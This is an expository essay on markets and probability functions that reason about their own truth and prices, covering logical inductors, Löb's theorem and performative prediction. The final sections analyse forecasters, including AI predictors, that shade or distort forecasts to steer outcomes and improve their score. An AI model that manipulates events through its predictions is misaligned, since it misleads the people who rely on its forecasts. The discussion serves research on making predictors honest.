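A market on truth also needs evidence about ordinary sentences. Usually, someone outside the market judges each claim and pays the winners. Demski replaces this judge with a trader who has unlimited wealth. This trader buys any number of shares in a claim at $1 once it is proved, and sells any number at any price above $0 once it is refuted. Someone who bought a share for 30 cents can sell it to this trader for $1 once the claim is proved, gaining the same 70 cents as if a judge had paid them.

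In the example of Alice and Bob, the price depends on their wealth. If Alice has W dollars and Bob still has 30 cents, the orders balance at a price of W/(W + 0.30) dollars. This is $0.90 if Alice has $2.70 and $0.99 if she has $29.70. As her wealth grows without limit, the price approaches $1.

Demski gives unlimited wealth to a trader who enforces the theorems of Peano arithmetic, along with classical logic for purely arithmetical sentences. Sentences about truth can still have prices between $0 and $1. Restall (1995) found a similar division in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*. Peano arithmetic becomes classical even when its axioms are stated in Łukasiewicz logic, but a truth predicate added to it doesn't have to be classical.

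A source of evidence with a limited budget would eventually run out of money, which Demski considers unreasonable for a source such as a robot's camera. Limited budgets suit weaker evidence better. For example, a trader who prefers simple hypotheses might buy shares in them until their prices rise a little.

Unlimited wealth is safe only if the trader never reverses its decisions. If it bought shares at $1 one day and sold them back for almost nothing the next, other traders could make unlimited profits. A trader that relies on proofs from a consistent theory never does this, so it only moves money from traders who were wrong to traders who were right. Two traders with unlimited wealth could also disagree about a claim. Demski suggests that one could be infinitely richer than the other, so that its evidence takes priority.

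### Infinitely many sentences

Brouwer's theorem covers any finite set of sentences, but Restall showed that Łukasiewicz logic has a problem with infinitely many sentences. For a sentence R, let Rn be the strong "and" of n copies of R, so R1 is R itself. If the degree of R is 1 − d, the degree of Rn is 1 − nd, or 0 once nd reaches 1. The diagonal lemma lets us choose R to be equivalent to "at least one of R1, R2, R3, ... is not true".

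In Łukasiewicz logic, the degree of an "every" sentence is the infimum of the degrees of its instances, the largest number not above any of them. The degree of R must therefore be 1 minus the infimum of the degrees of R1, R2, R3 and so on.

- If R has degree 1, every Rn has degree 1. The infimum is 1, so R should have degree 0.
- If R has degree 1 − d for some positive d, then Rn has degree 0 once n is large enough. The infimum is 0, so R should have degree 1.

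No degree of truth is consistent, but the formal theory still doesn't prove a contradiction, as Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson showed in 2000. Restall showed that the theory is omega-inconsistent, meaning that for some property, it proves that 0 has the property, that 1 has it, and so on for each number, but also proves that some number lacks it. That number can't be an ordinary whole number, so the theory can't be about only those.

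Changing the rule for "every" doesn't necessarily help. Fjellstad and Olsen (2020), in *IKT$^ω$ and Łukasiewicz-models*, treat "every" as an infinite strong "and", which adds up how far all the instances fall short of 1. They find that their models still can't include this kind of truth predicate. Bacon traces the problem to a rule about "some", which allows the step from "A implies that some number has property F" to "there is some number for which A implies that it has property F". He describes two fairly strong logics without this rule, but leaves open whether either can combine a truth predicate with the ordinary whole numbers.

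In a market that adds sentences over time, the problem appears only in the limit. Suppose that on day N, "every" and "some" cover only R1 to RN. The price of R is then N/(N + 1) dollars. On day 9, R costs $0.90 and R9 costs $0.10, which is consistent because 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. On day 99, R costs $0.99 and R9 costs $0.91. As N grows, the prices of R and each Rn approach $1. In the limit, R and all the Rn are completely true, even though R is equivalent to the claim that at least one Rn is not.

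*Development Processes* (2025) defends FS, another omega-inconsistent theory of truth, by letting a sentence be true at one stage and not at another. Arithmetic has only its ordinary numbers at each stage. Such changes are easier to accept for prices than for truth, since people expect prices to change as a market adds more sentences.

Demski and Garriga-Alonso try to give R a fixed degree by adding infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. With infinitesimals, an infinite list may have no infimum. For example, any infinitesimal e is below every number in the list 1, 1/2, 1/4, ..., but so is 2e, so no number is the largest one below the whole list. They therefore define the degree of "every" as the minimum over N sentences, where N is greater than every ordinary whole number but obeys the same basic laws of arithmetic. R then has degree 1 − 1/(N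 + 1), and RN has degree 1/(N + 1). The calculation is the same as for the market on day N, except that N is infinitely large.

Demski and Garriga-Alonso doubt that Peano arithmetic survives this change. Peano arithmetic requires every number to have a successor, but if "every number" covers only N things, there may be no number N + 1. They also worry that they have only described Tarski's hierarchy again, a series of theories each of which can express truth for smaller theories but not for itself. They have no proof either way.

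### Claims about exact values

Infinitesimals don't help with the sentence "My degree of truth is exactly 0", which a reader raised in response to *Infinitesimally False*. The sentence is completely true if its degree is 0 and completely false if its degree is anything else, even an infinitesimal. Its truth drops abruptly as soon as its degree rises above 0, just as the low-price claim's truth does at its threshold, so no degree is consistent.

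A reply in the discussion of *Infinitesimally False* accepts that the logic can handle only continuous truth functions, and calls this a real compromise but a smaller one than many other theories require. The logic can approximate the forbidden sentence by replacing "exactly 0" with a test whose result falls linearly from 1 at degree 0 to 0 at degree 1/n. The sentence that applies this test to itself is the liar built from n copies, and its degree is 1/(n + 1), or 0.01 with 99 copies. Increasing n sharpens the test and brings the degree closer to 0, but no test in the logic is perfectly sharp.

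The same limitation affects claims about the liar. If λ has degree v, "λ is equivalent to its own negation" has degree 1 − |2v − 1|. This is 1 only if v is exactly 1/2, so the claim is worth the full $1 only if the liar is exactly half true. But the claim would still be worth $0.98 if the liar had degree 0.51. The market can't offer a contract that is worth $1 if v is exactly 1/2 and nothing otherwise.

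Philosophers call this kind of objection a revenge paradox, because it uses the concepts in a proposed solution to construct a new liar paradox. A defender of the logic could answer that truth never has such precise boundaries, but that answer is less convincing for a market, where a program can easily check whether a posted price is $0. The market maker would have to refuse a contract that pays $1 today if its own price today is $0, and pays nothing otherwise. It could offer a contract that depends on yesterday's price instead, but the price would then alternate between $0 and $1.

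### Truth as the market's limiting price

Demski also considers defining a sentence's truth value as the limit its price approaches in the long run. A share in "s is true" is then worth the limit of the price of s. If evidence never changes once it arrives, anything the evidence establishes is also true under this definition.

Demski expects the T-schema to fail for some sentences under this definition, because no program can always work out which price the market will approach. The market may therefore give different prices to s and "s is true". Demski also objects that the market could settle on a wrong answer, and that the definition gives a truth value to everything the market trades, including nonsense.

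Defining truth as the limiting price can also confuse probability with degree of truth. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a theory can neither prove nor refute a sentence, a logical inductor's price for it approaches a number strictly between 0 and 1. A sentence of ordinary arithmetic is either true or false, so a limiting price of 0.7 represents permanent uncertainty about it. Under this definition, the sentence would instead be 70 percent true.

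### A probability function that describes itself

In a 2013 paper, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász used probabilities instead of degrees of truth. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. A language can't contain a truth predicate for all its own sentences, but it can contain a symbol for a function P that assigns each of them a probability.

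Their logic remains classical. A sentence is true or false in each possible world, and its probability is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. "G or not G" therefore always has probability 1, whereas the weak form of "λ or not λ" has degree 1/2 in Łukasiewicz logic.

Ideally, P would also describe itself exactly. For any rational numbers a and b, P(φ) would be between a and b if and only if the sentence "P(φ) is between a and b" had probability 1. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows why this is impossible. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) is less than 1, then the sentence "P(G) is less than 1" has probability 1, and so does G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, then the equivalent sentence "P(G) is less than 1" also has probability 1, so P(G) must be less than 1, which is again a contradiction.

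Christiano and colleagues therefore keep only one direction of the requirement:

if a < P(φ) < b, then the sentence "a < P(φ) < b" has probability 1.

Now let G be equivalent to "P(G) is less than 0.3". If P(G) were below 0.3, that fact would have probability 1, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.3, the same reasoning would make it 0. So P(G) must be 0.3. P then gives probability 1 to the claim that P(G) is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or within any narrower margin around 0.3, but the rule doesn't determine which side of 0.3 the value is on. Yudkowsky explains in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the reasoner gives a 30 percent chance to P(G) being slightly below 0.3 and a 70 percent chance to it being slightly above.

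To prove that such a function exists, Christiano and colleagues start with all the probability functions that give probability 1 to the theory's axioms. To each function Q in this set, they assign the set of functions that give probability 1 to every statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b" that is true when the symbol P means Q. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then gives a function that belongs to the set assigned to it, and so describes itself. The proof doesn't show how to compute this function. Logical inductors later achieved something similar with computable prices, though only in the long run.

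P obeys the weakened rule but can't give probability 1 to the general statement of that rule without contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) finds a related problem with the principle that anything with probability 1 also has probability 1 of having probability 1. Let λ now be equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". A theory that includes the principle can prove that λ does not have probability 1, and so can prove λ. If the theory also gives probability 1 to everything it proves, it contradicts itself. A probability function can still obey the principle, as long as the theory doesn't treat the principle as proved.

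Christiano and colleagues conclude that Tarski's result arises, in a sense, because complete certainty requires infinite precision. But allowing a small error doesn't remove every difficulty with infinitely many claims. In the example with 0.3, P assigns probability 0 to "P(G) is less than 0.3 − 1/n" for each n = 1, 2, 3, .... If the theory is ordinary set theory, it proves that any number below 0.3 is below 0.3 − 1/n for some n. So P assigns probability 0.3 to the claim that P(G) is less than 0.3 − 1/n for some n, even though it assigns probability 0 to the claim for each particular n. In the worlds where G is true, P(G) is infinitesimally below 0.3, and any n that satisfies the claim is larger than every ordinary whole number.

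## A question about what the market will believe later

The price a logical inductor will give a sentence on a future day is the output of a program, so traders can bet on that price today. Suppose a share costs 55 cents now and the market's estimate of next year's price is 60 cents. A trader could buy now, sell next year, and expect to gain 5 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in a logical inductor the gap between today's price and the estimated later price shrinks to zero.

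### No Expected Net Update

On day n, the question is about a later day m = f(n), where f is a fixed function. A program must be able to compute m from n in a number of steps polynomial in m. Both m = n + 1 and m = 2^n qualify. This requirement lets a fast trader work out, when day m arrives, which earlier question was about that day.

Let φ1, φ2, φ3, ... be sentences that a fast program can list. The No Expected Net Update theorem states that, as n grows,

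Pn(φn) − En[Pm(φn)] → 0.

Here Pn(φn) is the price of φn on day n, Pm(φn) is its price on the later day, and En[X] is the market's day-n estimate of a quantity X. If the market assigns equal probability to later prices of 0.9 and 0.3, the price on day n must be close to 0.6.

Ordinary probability theory has the same rule for new evidence. A detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince him that Miss Scarlet is guilty should already think she is. A logical inductor's prices also change because its traders have had more time to compute, and the theorem covers those changes too.

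The proof compares a share in φn with a contract that pays Pm(φn) dollars. The two cost nearly the same on day m, because the market can estimate its own current prices accurately. If the share costs 55 cents today and the contract costs 60, a trader can buy the share, sell the contract, keep the 5 cents, and close both positions on day m at almost no cost. If gaps of this size kept appearing, the trader could repeat this forever while limiting the amount at stake at any one time.

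The theorem rules out only errors in a predictable direction. In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner who gives φ a probability of 0.5 today and expects to have computed whether φ is true by the later day. But the reasoner also expects to respond by giving φ a probability of 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The expected later probability is still 0.5, so the theorem allows this even though the reasoner expects to be completely wrong.

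### Self-Trust

A second theorem, Self-Trust, excludes that case. Roughly, given that the later price of φn will be above p, the market gives φn a chance of at least about p today. The exact statement uses a ramp R, which is 0 if the later price is p or less, 1 if it is at least p + δ, and a straight line in between. The width δ can be any positive rational number, and both p and δ can change from day to day. Let 1(φn) be 1 if φn is true and 0 if it is false. Then

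En[1(φn) × R] ≥ p × En[R] − εn,

where the error εn shrinks to zero as n grows.

Suppose φn costs 30 cents today, and the market gives a 10 percent chance to a later price above 0.95. Ignoring the ramp's width and the error, a share that pays only if φn is true and its later price is above 0.95 must cost at least 9.5 cents today. Dividing by the 10 percent chance gives φn a probability of at least 95 percent if its later price is above 0.95. So a high later price can be strong evidence for φn even when today's price is low. The insane reasoner fails this test because such a share would be worth nothing to it.

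The error matters more when the high price is unlikely. If εn is 0.001, the guarantee in this example falls from 95 to 94 percent. If the chance of a later price above 0.95 were only 0.001, the same error would leave no guarantee.

The proof again starts on day m, when the price of φn is known and R can be computed from it. If p = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and the price on day m is 0.85, then R is 0.5. Half a share of φn costs 42.5 cents, which is more than half of 80 cents. R shares cost more than R times p whenever R is above zero, because the price is then above p. The same kind of trade as before carries this inequality back to day n. The traders who enforce it buy or sell R shares, and their orders have to vary continuously with the price, so R can't have a jump.

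### The delayed low-price sentence

Let φn be true exactly when its own price on day m is below 0.5. Traders keep the price on day m close to 0.5, as they do with the ordinary low-price claim. Today's price must also be close to 0.5, by No Expected Net Update. The market's answer changes sharply with the information available about the day-m price.

| Information about the later price | Chance the market gives φn today |
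|---|---|
| None | About 0.5 |
| It is at least 0.5 | Close to 0 |
| It is below 0.5 | Close to 1 |
| It is extremely close to 0.5 | About 0.5 |

By definition, φn is false if the later price is at least 0.5. If we learn only that the later price is extremely close to 0.5, we still don't know whether it is below 0.5, and the market already expected a price that close.

Replacing the ramp with a sharp test would make Self-Trust false. With p = 0.5, the sharp version would require the sentence "φn is true and its later price is at least 0.5" to cost at least half as much as the sentence "the later price of φn is at least 0.5". The second sentence is equivalent to the negation of φn and costs about 50 cents, so the first would have to cost at least about 25 cents. But the theory refutes the first sentence, so its price approaches zero.

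The inequality holds with a ramp. If R rises from 0 at a later price of 0.5 to 1 at 0.51, then R is almost zero, because the later price is at most slightly above 0.5, and both sides of the inequality are almost zero too. If R instead rises from 0 at 0.49 to 1 at 0.495, it equals 1 at every price near 0.5, so the left side is about 0.5 and the right side is about 0.49.

Garrabrant and colleagues explain that exact information about the later price would let today's market do better than the later market. On day m, traders can't tell which side of 0.5 the price is on. Anyone who learns in advance which side it is on knows whether φn is true and has no reason to defer to the later price.

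### Van Fraassen's reflection principle

Philosophers have debated a similar rule for people since 1984, when Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle he called Reflection. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it as

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r.

Cr0 is a person's present degree of belief, Cr1 is their degree of belief at some later time, and the vertical bar means "given that". A person who follows the rule treats their later self as an expert.

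Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book made of bets at different times. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she will be 90 percent sure of A tomorrow, but that A would have only a 40 percent chance of being true if she were. A bookmaker buys a share in A from her for 40 cents, and the sale is cancelled unless she is 90 percent sure tomorrow. If she is, he sells her a share for 90 cents, and she loses 50 cents on the two trades whether or not A is true. He also offers her a side bet today, which she considers fair, that pays her 25 cents if she becomes 90 percent sure and costs her 25 cents if she doesn't. Altogether, she loses 25 cents whether or not she becomes 90 percent sure.

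Many counterexamples show that Ann may still be right to hold these beliefs. Briggs collects six kinds, including these:

- David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99 percent sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they will take it shouldn't become 99 percent sure now.
- William Talbott's diner is eating spaghetti and expects to forget it. Later they will remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten, but they shouldn't lower their present belief to 10 percent.
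- In an example by Patrick Maher, a persuasive magician can convince you that he knows how a coin landed. You are only 90 percent sure that he does know, so the fact that he will convince you it landed heads shouldn't make you certain of heads now.

Most replies keep some of the principle. Briggs proposes that people should obey Reflection if they are certain they will update on true evidence by the standard rule of probability theory, and should nearly obey it if they are nearly certain. On this view, the Dutch book against Ann shows that she doubts herself, not that she is incoherent. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, rejects the Dutch book argument but holds that under suitable conditions it is irrational to carry out a change of belief that violates Reflection. Van Fraassen (1995) later defended the principle without using Dutch books, and compared the critics' examples to the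 case of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would disturb his judgment. Spohn (2023) says it is now well known that the principle holds only under restrictions.

A logical inductor that runs as designed meets something like Briggs's condition. It keeps its past prices and theorems, so it doesn't forget what it has learned, as the person in the spaghetti example does. Its deductive process releases only theorems, and nothing changes its list of traders. Self-Trust is therefore plausible for this kind of reasoner even if Reflection is a poor rule for people.

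The delayed low-price sentence is a different kind of counterexample, because it doesn't depend on drugs, forgetting or misleading information. If A is "tomorrow I will be less than 50 percent sure of A", then given that I will be 60 percent sure of A tomorrow, A is certainly false. Excluding malfunctions doesn't help, and neither does assuming that people always know their own degrees of belief exactly, since no degree of belief in A would then be consistent tomorrow. Self-Trust deals with this case by limiting how precisely today's market can condition on the later price.

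### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Even this degree of self-trust is impossible for a consistent proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Let □φ be the arithmetical statement that a theory proves φ. The natural way to express the theory's trust in its own proofs would be for it to prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ. Löb's theorem of 1955, whose proof uses the diagonal lemma, states that if a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic proves □φ → φ, it also proves φ. A theory that proved □φ → φ for every φ would therefore prove every sentence, and so be inconsistent.

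1. The lemma supplies a sentence ψ for which the theory proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
2. If the theory proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ, by step 1. It can check its own proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ as well, and therefore φ. The theory can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. Suppose the theory also proves □φ → φ. Together with step 2, this gives □ψ → φ.
4. By step 1, □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so the theory proves ψ.
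5. Since the theory proves ψ, it proves □ψ, and step 3 then gives φ.

By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved □φ → φ for every φ would prove everything, including 1 = 2. If φ is "1 = 2", then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that the theory is consistent. In that case Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

Self-Trust gives the market something close to a belief in its own consistency. Let every φn be "1 = 2" and let p be 0.95. The left side of the inequality is then almost zero, so En[R] must approach zero too. The market therefore becomes nearly certain that its price for "1 = 2" on day m won't be clearly above 0.95. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because each claim is about one specified day and a finite computation can settle it.

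Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result about proofs. For any computable function g, the price of "no proof of at most g(n) symbols derives a contradiction from Peano arithmetic" approaches $1 as n grows, assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent. But the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which covers proofs of every length, approaches a value strictly between $0 and $1.

### What Self-Trust gives an embedded agent

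An embedded agent is part of the world it predicts, so it also has to predict its own later beliefs. If it can expect those beliefs to be accurate, it has a reason to wait before acting. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a related theorem about estimates of value and illustrate it with a bundle of goods. Suppose a bundle costs 70 cents, and an agent thinks it is equally likely to value the bundle at 90 cents or 30 cents next week. Its estimate today is 60 cents, so buying now would lose 10 cents on average. If it waits and buys only at the higher estimate, it gains 20 cents half the time, or 10 cents on average. This calculation works because the agent now expects the bundle to be worth 90 cents on average if its later estimate is 90 cents.

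The theorem applies to a long sequence of such decisions but guarantees nothing about any single one. A market remains a logical inductor even if someone sets all its prices to zero on one day, and the agent could make its most important choice on that day.

The theorems also assume a sentence that contains the market's whole program, including the process that supplies its evidence. For a market on arithmetic, that process is a theorem prover, whose program the market's designers can write down. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that the market could also trade on the pixels of a camera image, but leave the details to future work. A sentence about the later prices of such a market would have to include a program that computes the camera's future images, and nobody has such a program.

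An agent may want to prevent its later beliefs even if it trusts them completely. Suppose a bank will fail tomorrow if and only if tomorrow's price for its failure is above 50 cents, because its depositors watch the market. Today's market gives a 40 percent chance to a price near $1 tomorrow and a 60 percent chance to a price near zero. Today's price is 40 cents, as No Expected Net Update requires. Self-Trust also holds, since the bank is certain to fail if tomorrow's price is above 95 cents. An agent with $1,000 in the bank expects to lose $400 and would pay almost that much to keep tomorrow's price low, even though it expects that price to be right either way.

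An agent can also prefer a later market belief that it knows will be wrong. The writer who gets to work when the market doubts her is most likely to finish her draft when the price is 0. Someone who only wants the draft finished would choose that price, even though it is the least accurate one possible.

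## A lone forecaster whose forecast moves the outcome

Someone who wants a draft finished may prefer a wrong forecast because of its effect on the writer. An expert who cares only about her accuracy score can also have a reason to publish one. Suppose she publishes the chance p that a festival will sell out, and a higher forecast makes more people hurry to buy tickets, so the true chance is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The self-consistent forecast, where f(p) = p, is 0.4.

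The festival pays her by a proper scoring rule, a payment rule under which an honest forecast earns most as long as the forecast doesn't affect the event. It deducts her squared error from a fixed fee: (1 − p)² dollars if the festival sells out and p² dollars if it doesn't. If the chance of a sell-out is q, the average deduction is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term, (p − q)², measures how far the forecast is from the chance. The second, q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest when q is 0.5. If q were fixed, the expert could change only the first term, so she would report q. But here q is 0.2 + 0.5p, and the average deduction simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p, so she does best by reporting 0, although the chance of a sell-out is then 0.2. This costs her 20 cents on average, whereas the accurate forecast of 0.4 would cost her 24 cents. Reporting 0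 adds 4 cents to the deduction for inaccuracy but takes 8 cents off the deduction for unpredictability.

The size of the error depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to whatever happened, so a forecast of 0 risks an unlimited penalty. Under that rule she reports about 0.18, and the event's chance is then about 0.29.

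The forecaster is tempted to misreport because a small misreport barely increases the penalty for inaccuracy, which depends on the square of the error. Lowering the forecast from 0.40 to 0.39 adds only 0.0025 cents to that penalty. It also lowers the chance of a sell-out by half a percentage point, which saves about 0.1 cents.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein, Cooper and Hudson, calls a forecast performatively optimal if it earns the highest expected score when its effect on the outcome is included. They treat a forecast as honest if it is self-consistent, meaning that the expert still believes it after publishing it. For every strictly proper rule (one that makes honesty the only best choice when forecasts have no effect) and every self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function for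 which some other forecast earns more. They also prove that if a smooth response function is drawn at random from a broad class, an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never self-consistent. It can be self-consistent only if the gain from a small change in the event's probability is exactly zero, as it is for squared error at 0.5.

### Drift and reversion

The direction of the error depends on how people react to the forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) compares two kinds of reaction. Let c be the chance of the event before anyone publishes a forecast.

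In the drift model, the chance moves from c towards the forecast p and becomes αp + (1 − α)c. In the festival example, α = 0.5 and c = 0.4. The expert's forecasts in this model are too extreme, falling below c when c is under 0.5 and above c when it is over 0.5.

In the reversion model, an extreme forecast pulls the chance towards 0.5, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home. The chance is 0.5w + (1 − w)c, where w = 4(p − 0.5)². If c is 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 reduces the chance to 0.69. Under squared error, the expert reports about 0.68 and the chance is then 0.76, so her forecast is now too moderate. Therefore, a reader who knows that the expert is shading her forecasts can't correct them without knowing how the public reacts.

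Chan also considers audits that charge the expert for reporting anything other than c. Suppose the festival adds an average charge of (k/2)(p − c)² dollars. The expert then reports 0.4 − 0.1/k, which is 0.3 if k is 1 and 0.39 if k is 10. Her report stays below 0.4 for any finite k. Chan proposes dropping the scoring rule and paying a fixed salary, so that the audit charge is the only part of her pay that the expert can influence.

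That remedy needs an auditor who already knows something about c, as Chan acknowledges. Under reversion, it also leads the expert to publish the wrong number. When c is 0.8, the self-consistent forecast is about 0.73, so an expert who followed the auditor and published 0.8 would mislead her readers.

### Scoring rules that limit the error

The festival could instead look for a better scoring rule. A theorem published by Gneiting and Raftery in 2007 describes all the candidates. For a yes-or-no event, the expected score under a proper rule is

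G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where G is a convex function and g is its slope. Setting q = f(p) and maximizing gives, for an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1,

f(p) − p = −f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p),

where the dashes stand for slopes. The error is thus the public's responsiveness multiplied by a ratio that the designer of the rule can choose. For squared error, the ratio is p − 0.5. If g(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere, so a large K makes the error small. With K = 50, the festival's expert reports 0.42 and the chance is 0.41.

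Oesterheld and colleagues use rules of this kind to prove that a scoring rule can make the error of every optimal forecast as small as desired, provided the event has two outcomes and the slope of f has a known limit. If the absolute value of the slope is always less than 1, the rule can also keep the forecast close to the only self-consistent one.

The stakes under such a rule are very uneven. With K = 50, the expert loses about 4,000 times as much from a small misreport when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. A human expert might lose thousands of dollars in one case and less than a dollar in the other, and an AI system trained this way might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

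Even an accurate expert can prefer one self-consistent forecast to another. In an example from the same paper, the chance of a bank run has self-consistent values of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The exponential rule pays more for honest forecasts that are high, so with K = 50 the expert reports about 0.93, which makes the chance of a run about 0.92. The mirror image of the rule would lead her to a forecast near 0.1, so the choice of payment rule influences whether the bank survives.

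With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function with a given limit on its slope. When that limit is small, the smallest error a rule can guarantee is at least roughly proportional to it. The exponential method works by making G curve sharply compared with its slope. The possible forecasts of three outcomes form a triangle, and no convex function can curve that sharply in every direction throughout the triangle.

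Oesterheld and colleagues measured typical errors under squared-error scoring by generating 1,000 random linear response functions for five outcomes. They dropped 52 because the calculations took too long. In the other 948, the average distance between the optimal forecast and the true chances was 0.100, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138. The average distance between the optimal forecast and the self-consistent forecast was 0.152.

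These figures depend on how the simulation generated its response functions, and nobody has measured how strongly real forecasts affect five-way outcomes. The strength of the influence correlated only weakly with the error (0.31). The location of the self-consistent forecast mattered more. In the festival example, if that forecast were exactly 0.5, the average deduction would be 25 cents whatever the expert reported, so she would neither gain nor lose by misreporting.

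### Leaving out the forecast's own effect

The expert's problem arises because she chooses the forecast and its effect together. She could instead treat the chance produced by her current forecast as fixed and ask which forecast would have the best expected score. A forecast is performatively stable if it has the best expected score given the chance it produces. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones. In the festival example, the stable forecast is 0.4 and the optimal one is 0.

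An online post by Treutlein and Hudson examines procedures that lead to stable forecasts. In machine learning, an operation called a stop-gradient makes a training program treat a quantity as constant when it calculates how to improve. Here that quantity is the chance of the event.

If the forecaster starts at 0.4 and treats the chance as fixed at 0.4, no small change reduces the expected squared error, so the forecast stays at 0.4. If the forecaster also counts the forecast's effect on the chance, the expected squared error falls by 0.1 for each unit the forecast falls, so the forecast falls to 0.

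Repeated retraining also leaves the effect out. Starting from 0, it gives the festival forecasts of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, which converge to 0.4 because the forecast's influence is weak enough. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that when a model makes many predictions at once and their influence is only slightly too strong to guarantee convergence, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as any problem in PPAD. This holds even with squared error and a linear response.

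A system can also learn from single outcomes by moving its forecast a little towards 1 if the event happened and towards 0 if it didn't. On average, this moves the forecast from p towards f(p). Suppose a second system instead tries many forecasts and records the average error of each. It finds an average error of 0.20 for a forecast of 0 and 0.24 for a forecast of 0.4, so it chooses 0. Both systems see the same kind of data, and the second steers the outcome only because it chooses its forecast by comparing average errors.

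If engineers train several versions of a system and keep the one with the lowest error, they favour versions that make events predictable, even if each version ignores its own effect on events while learning. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) adds that a system trained only on historical data might start to steer outcomes once it is in use and can affect them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore requires that neither the training process nor its objective reward a forecast for its consequences.

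Treutlein and Hudson's result on regret depends heavily on what the expert is compared with. They compare her with a rival who knows the chance of each event but can't change it. If the expert reports 0 for every festival, the rival reports 0.2 and loses 16 cents per festival, 4 cents less than the expert, so her regret grows by 4 cents each time. If she reports 0.4, she has no regret. Under mild conditions, average regret falls to zero if and only if the average gap between forecast and chance does, although the forecasts may keep switching between several self-consistent values. If the comparison instead includes what another forecast would have caused, an expert who reports 0 has no regret, and one who reports 0.4 has a regret of 4 cents per festival.

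In a related result, Perdomo proves that a forecasting rule which passes a suitable set of calibration tests is also stable. Most of these results assume either that the expert knows the response function or that the function stays the same over a long series of events. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study learning from people who have already reacted to the forecasts. They find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In their worst case, the people in the sample make the forecasts come true while the wider population does the opposite.

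### Many small traders

A market can produce a self-consistent price even when every trader accounts for their own influence on it, as long as no trader has much influence. In Treutlein and Hudson's market model, each trader submits one forecast and has a fixed weight representing their share of the market's capital. The price is the weighted average of the forecasts, and the event happens with probability f(price). Each trader then receives a score for their own forecast under a proper scoring rule.

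A trader with weight w moves the chance only w times as much as a lone expert would. The gap between that trader's forecast and the true chance is therefore at most w times |f′ × g/g′|, the expression for a lone expert. With squared-error scoring and traders of equal weight, the festival's price is (0.4 − 0.5w)/(1 − w), or 0 if that is negative.

| Number of equal traders | Price | Chance of a sell-out | Error |
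|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.350 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.389 | 0.394 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.001 |

How small a trader has to be depends on how sharply the chance responds to the price. Suppose a claim's chance falls linearly from 1 at a price of 0.29 to 0 at a price of 0.31. The self-consistent price is about 0.304. With 100 equal traders, the price is 0.306 but the chance is only 0.21, because each trader controls one percent of the price and a one-point change in the price changes the chance by 50 points. With 10,000 traders, the gap between price and chance falls to about a tenth of a percentage point. The result doesn't apply if the response has a jump, as with a claim that is true exactly when its price is below a threshold.

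One large trader can also make the price inaccurate. If a single trader has half the weight in the festival market and the rest belongs to very small traders, the large trader reports 0.34 and the small ones report 0.38. The price is 0.36 and the chance is 0.38, so the small traders are right and the price is too low. In a real market, they could buy more shares until the price rose. The model doesn't allow this because it fixes each trader's weight in advance.

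The traders also have to act separately. If all 100 agreed to report 0, each would lose 20 cents on average instead of about 24. The agreement would be hard to keep, because a single trader who reported 0.2 while the others reported 0 would lose only about 16 cents. But if one person controlled all 100 accounts, they would report 0 on every one and behave like the lone expert.

Treutlein and Hudson also assume that everyone knows the response function, that traders submit forecasts only once, and that no trader randomizes. Under these assumptions, they describe what an equilibrium looks like but don't prove that one exists. The table shows that the festival market has one. Real traders have to learn how the public reacts, and they can move the price many times before the event. The model supports the idea that dividing influence among many traders reduces the incentive to steer, but it doesn't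 show that an actual market would find the self-consistent price.

### Paying forecasters for beating each other

A festival with only two experts can get the same effect by paying each of them for being more accurate than the other. Suppose it publishes the average of their forecasts, and each expert receives the other's squared error minus her own. If one expert reports 0.4 and the other reports p, the chance is 0.3 + 0.25p, and the second expert's average gain is

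−0.5(p − 0.4)².

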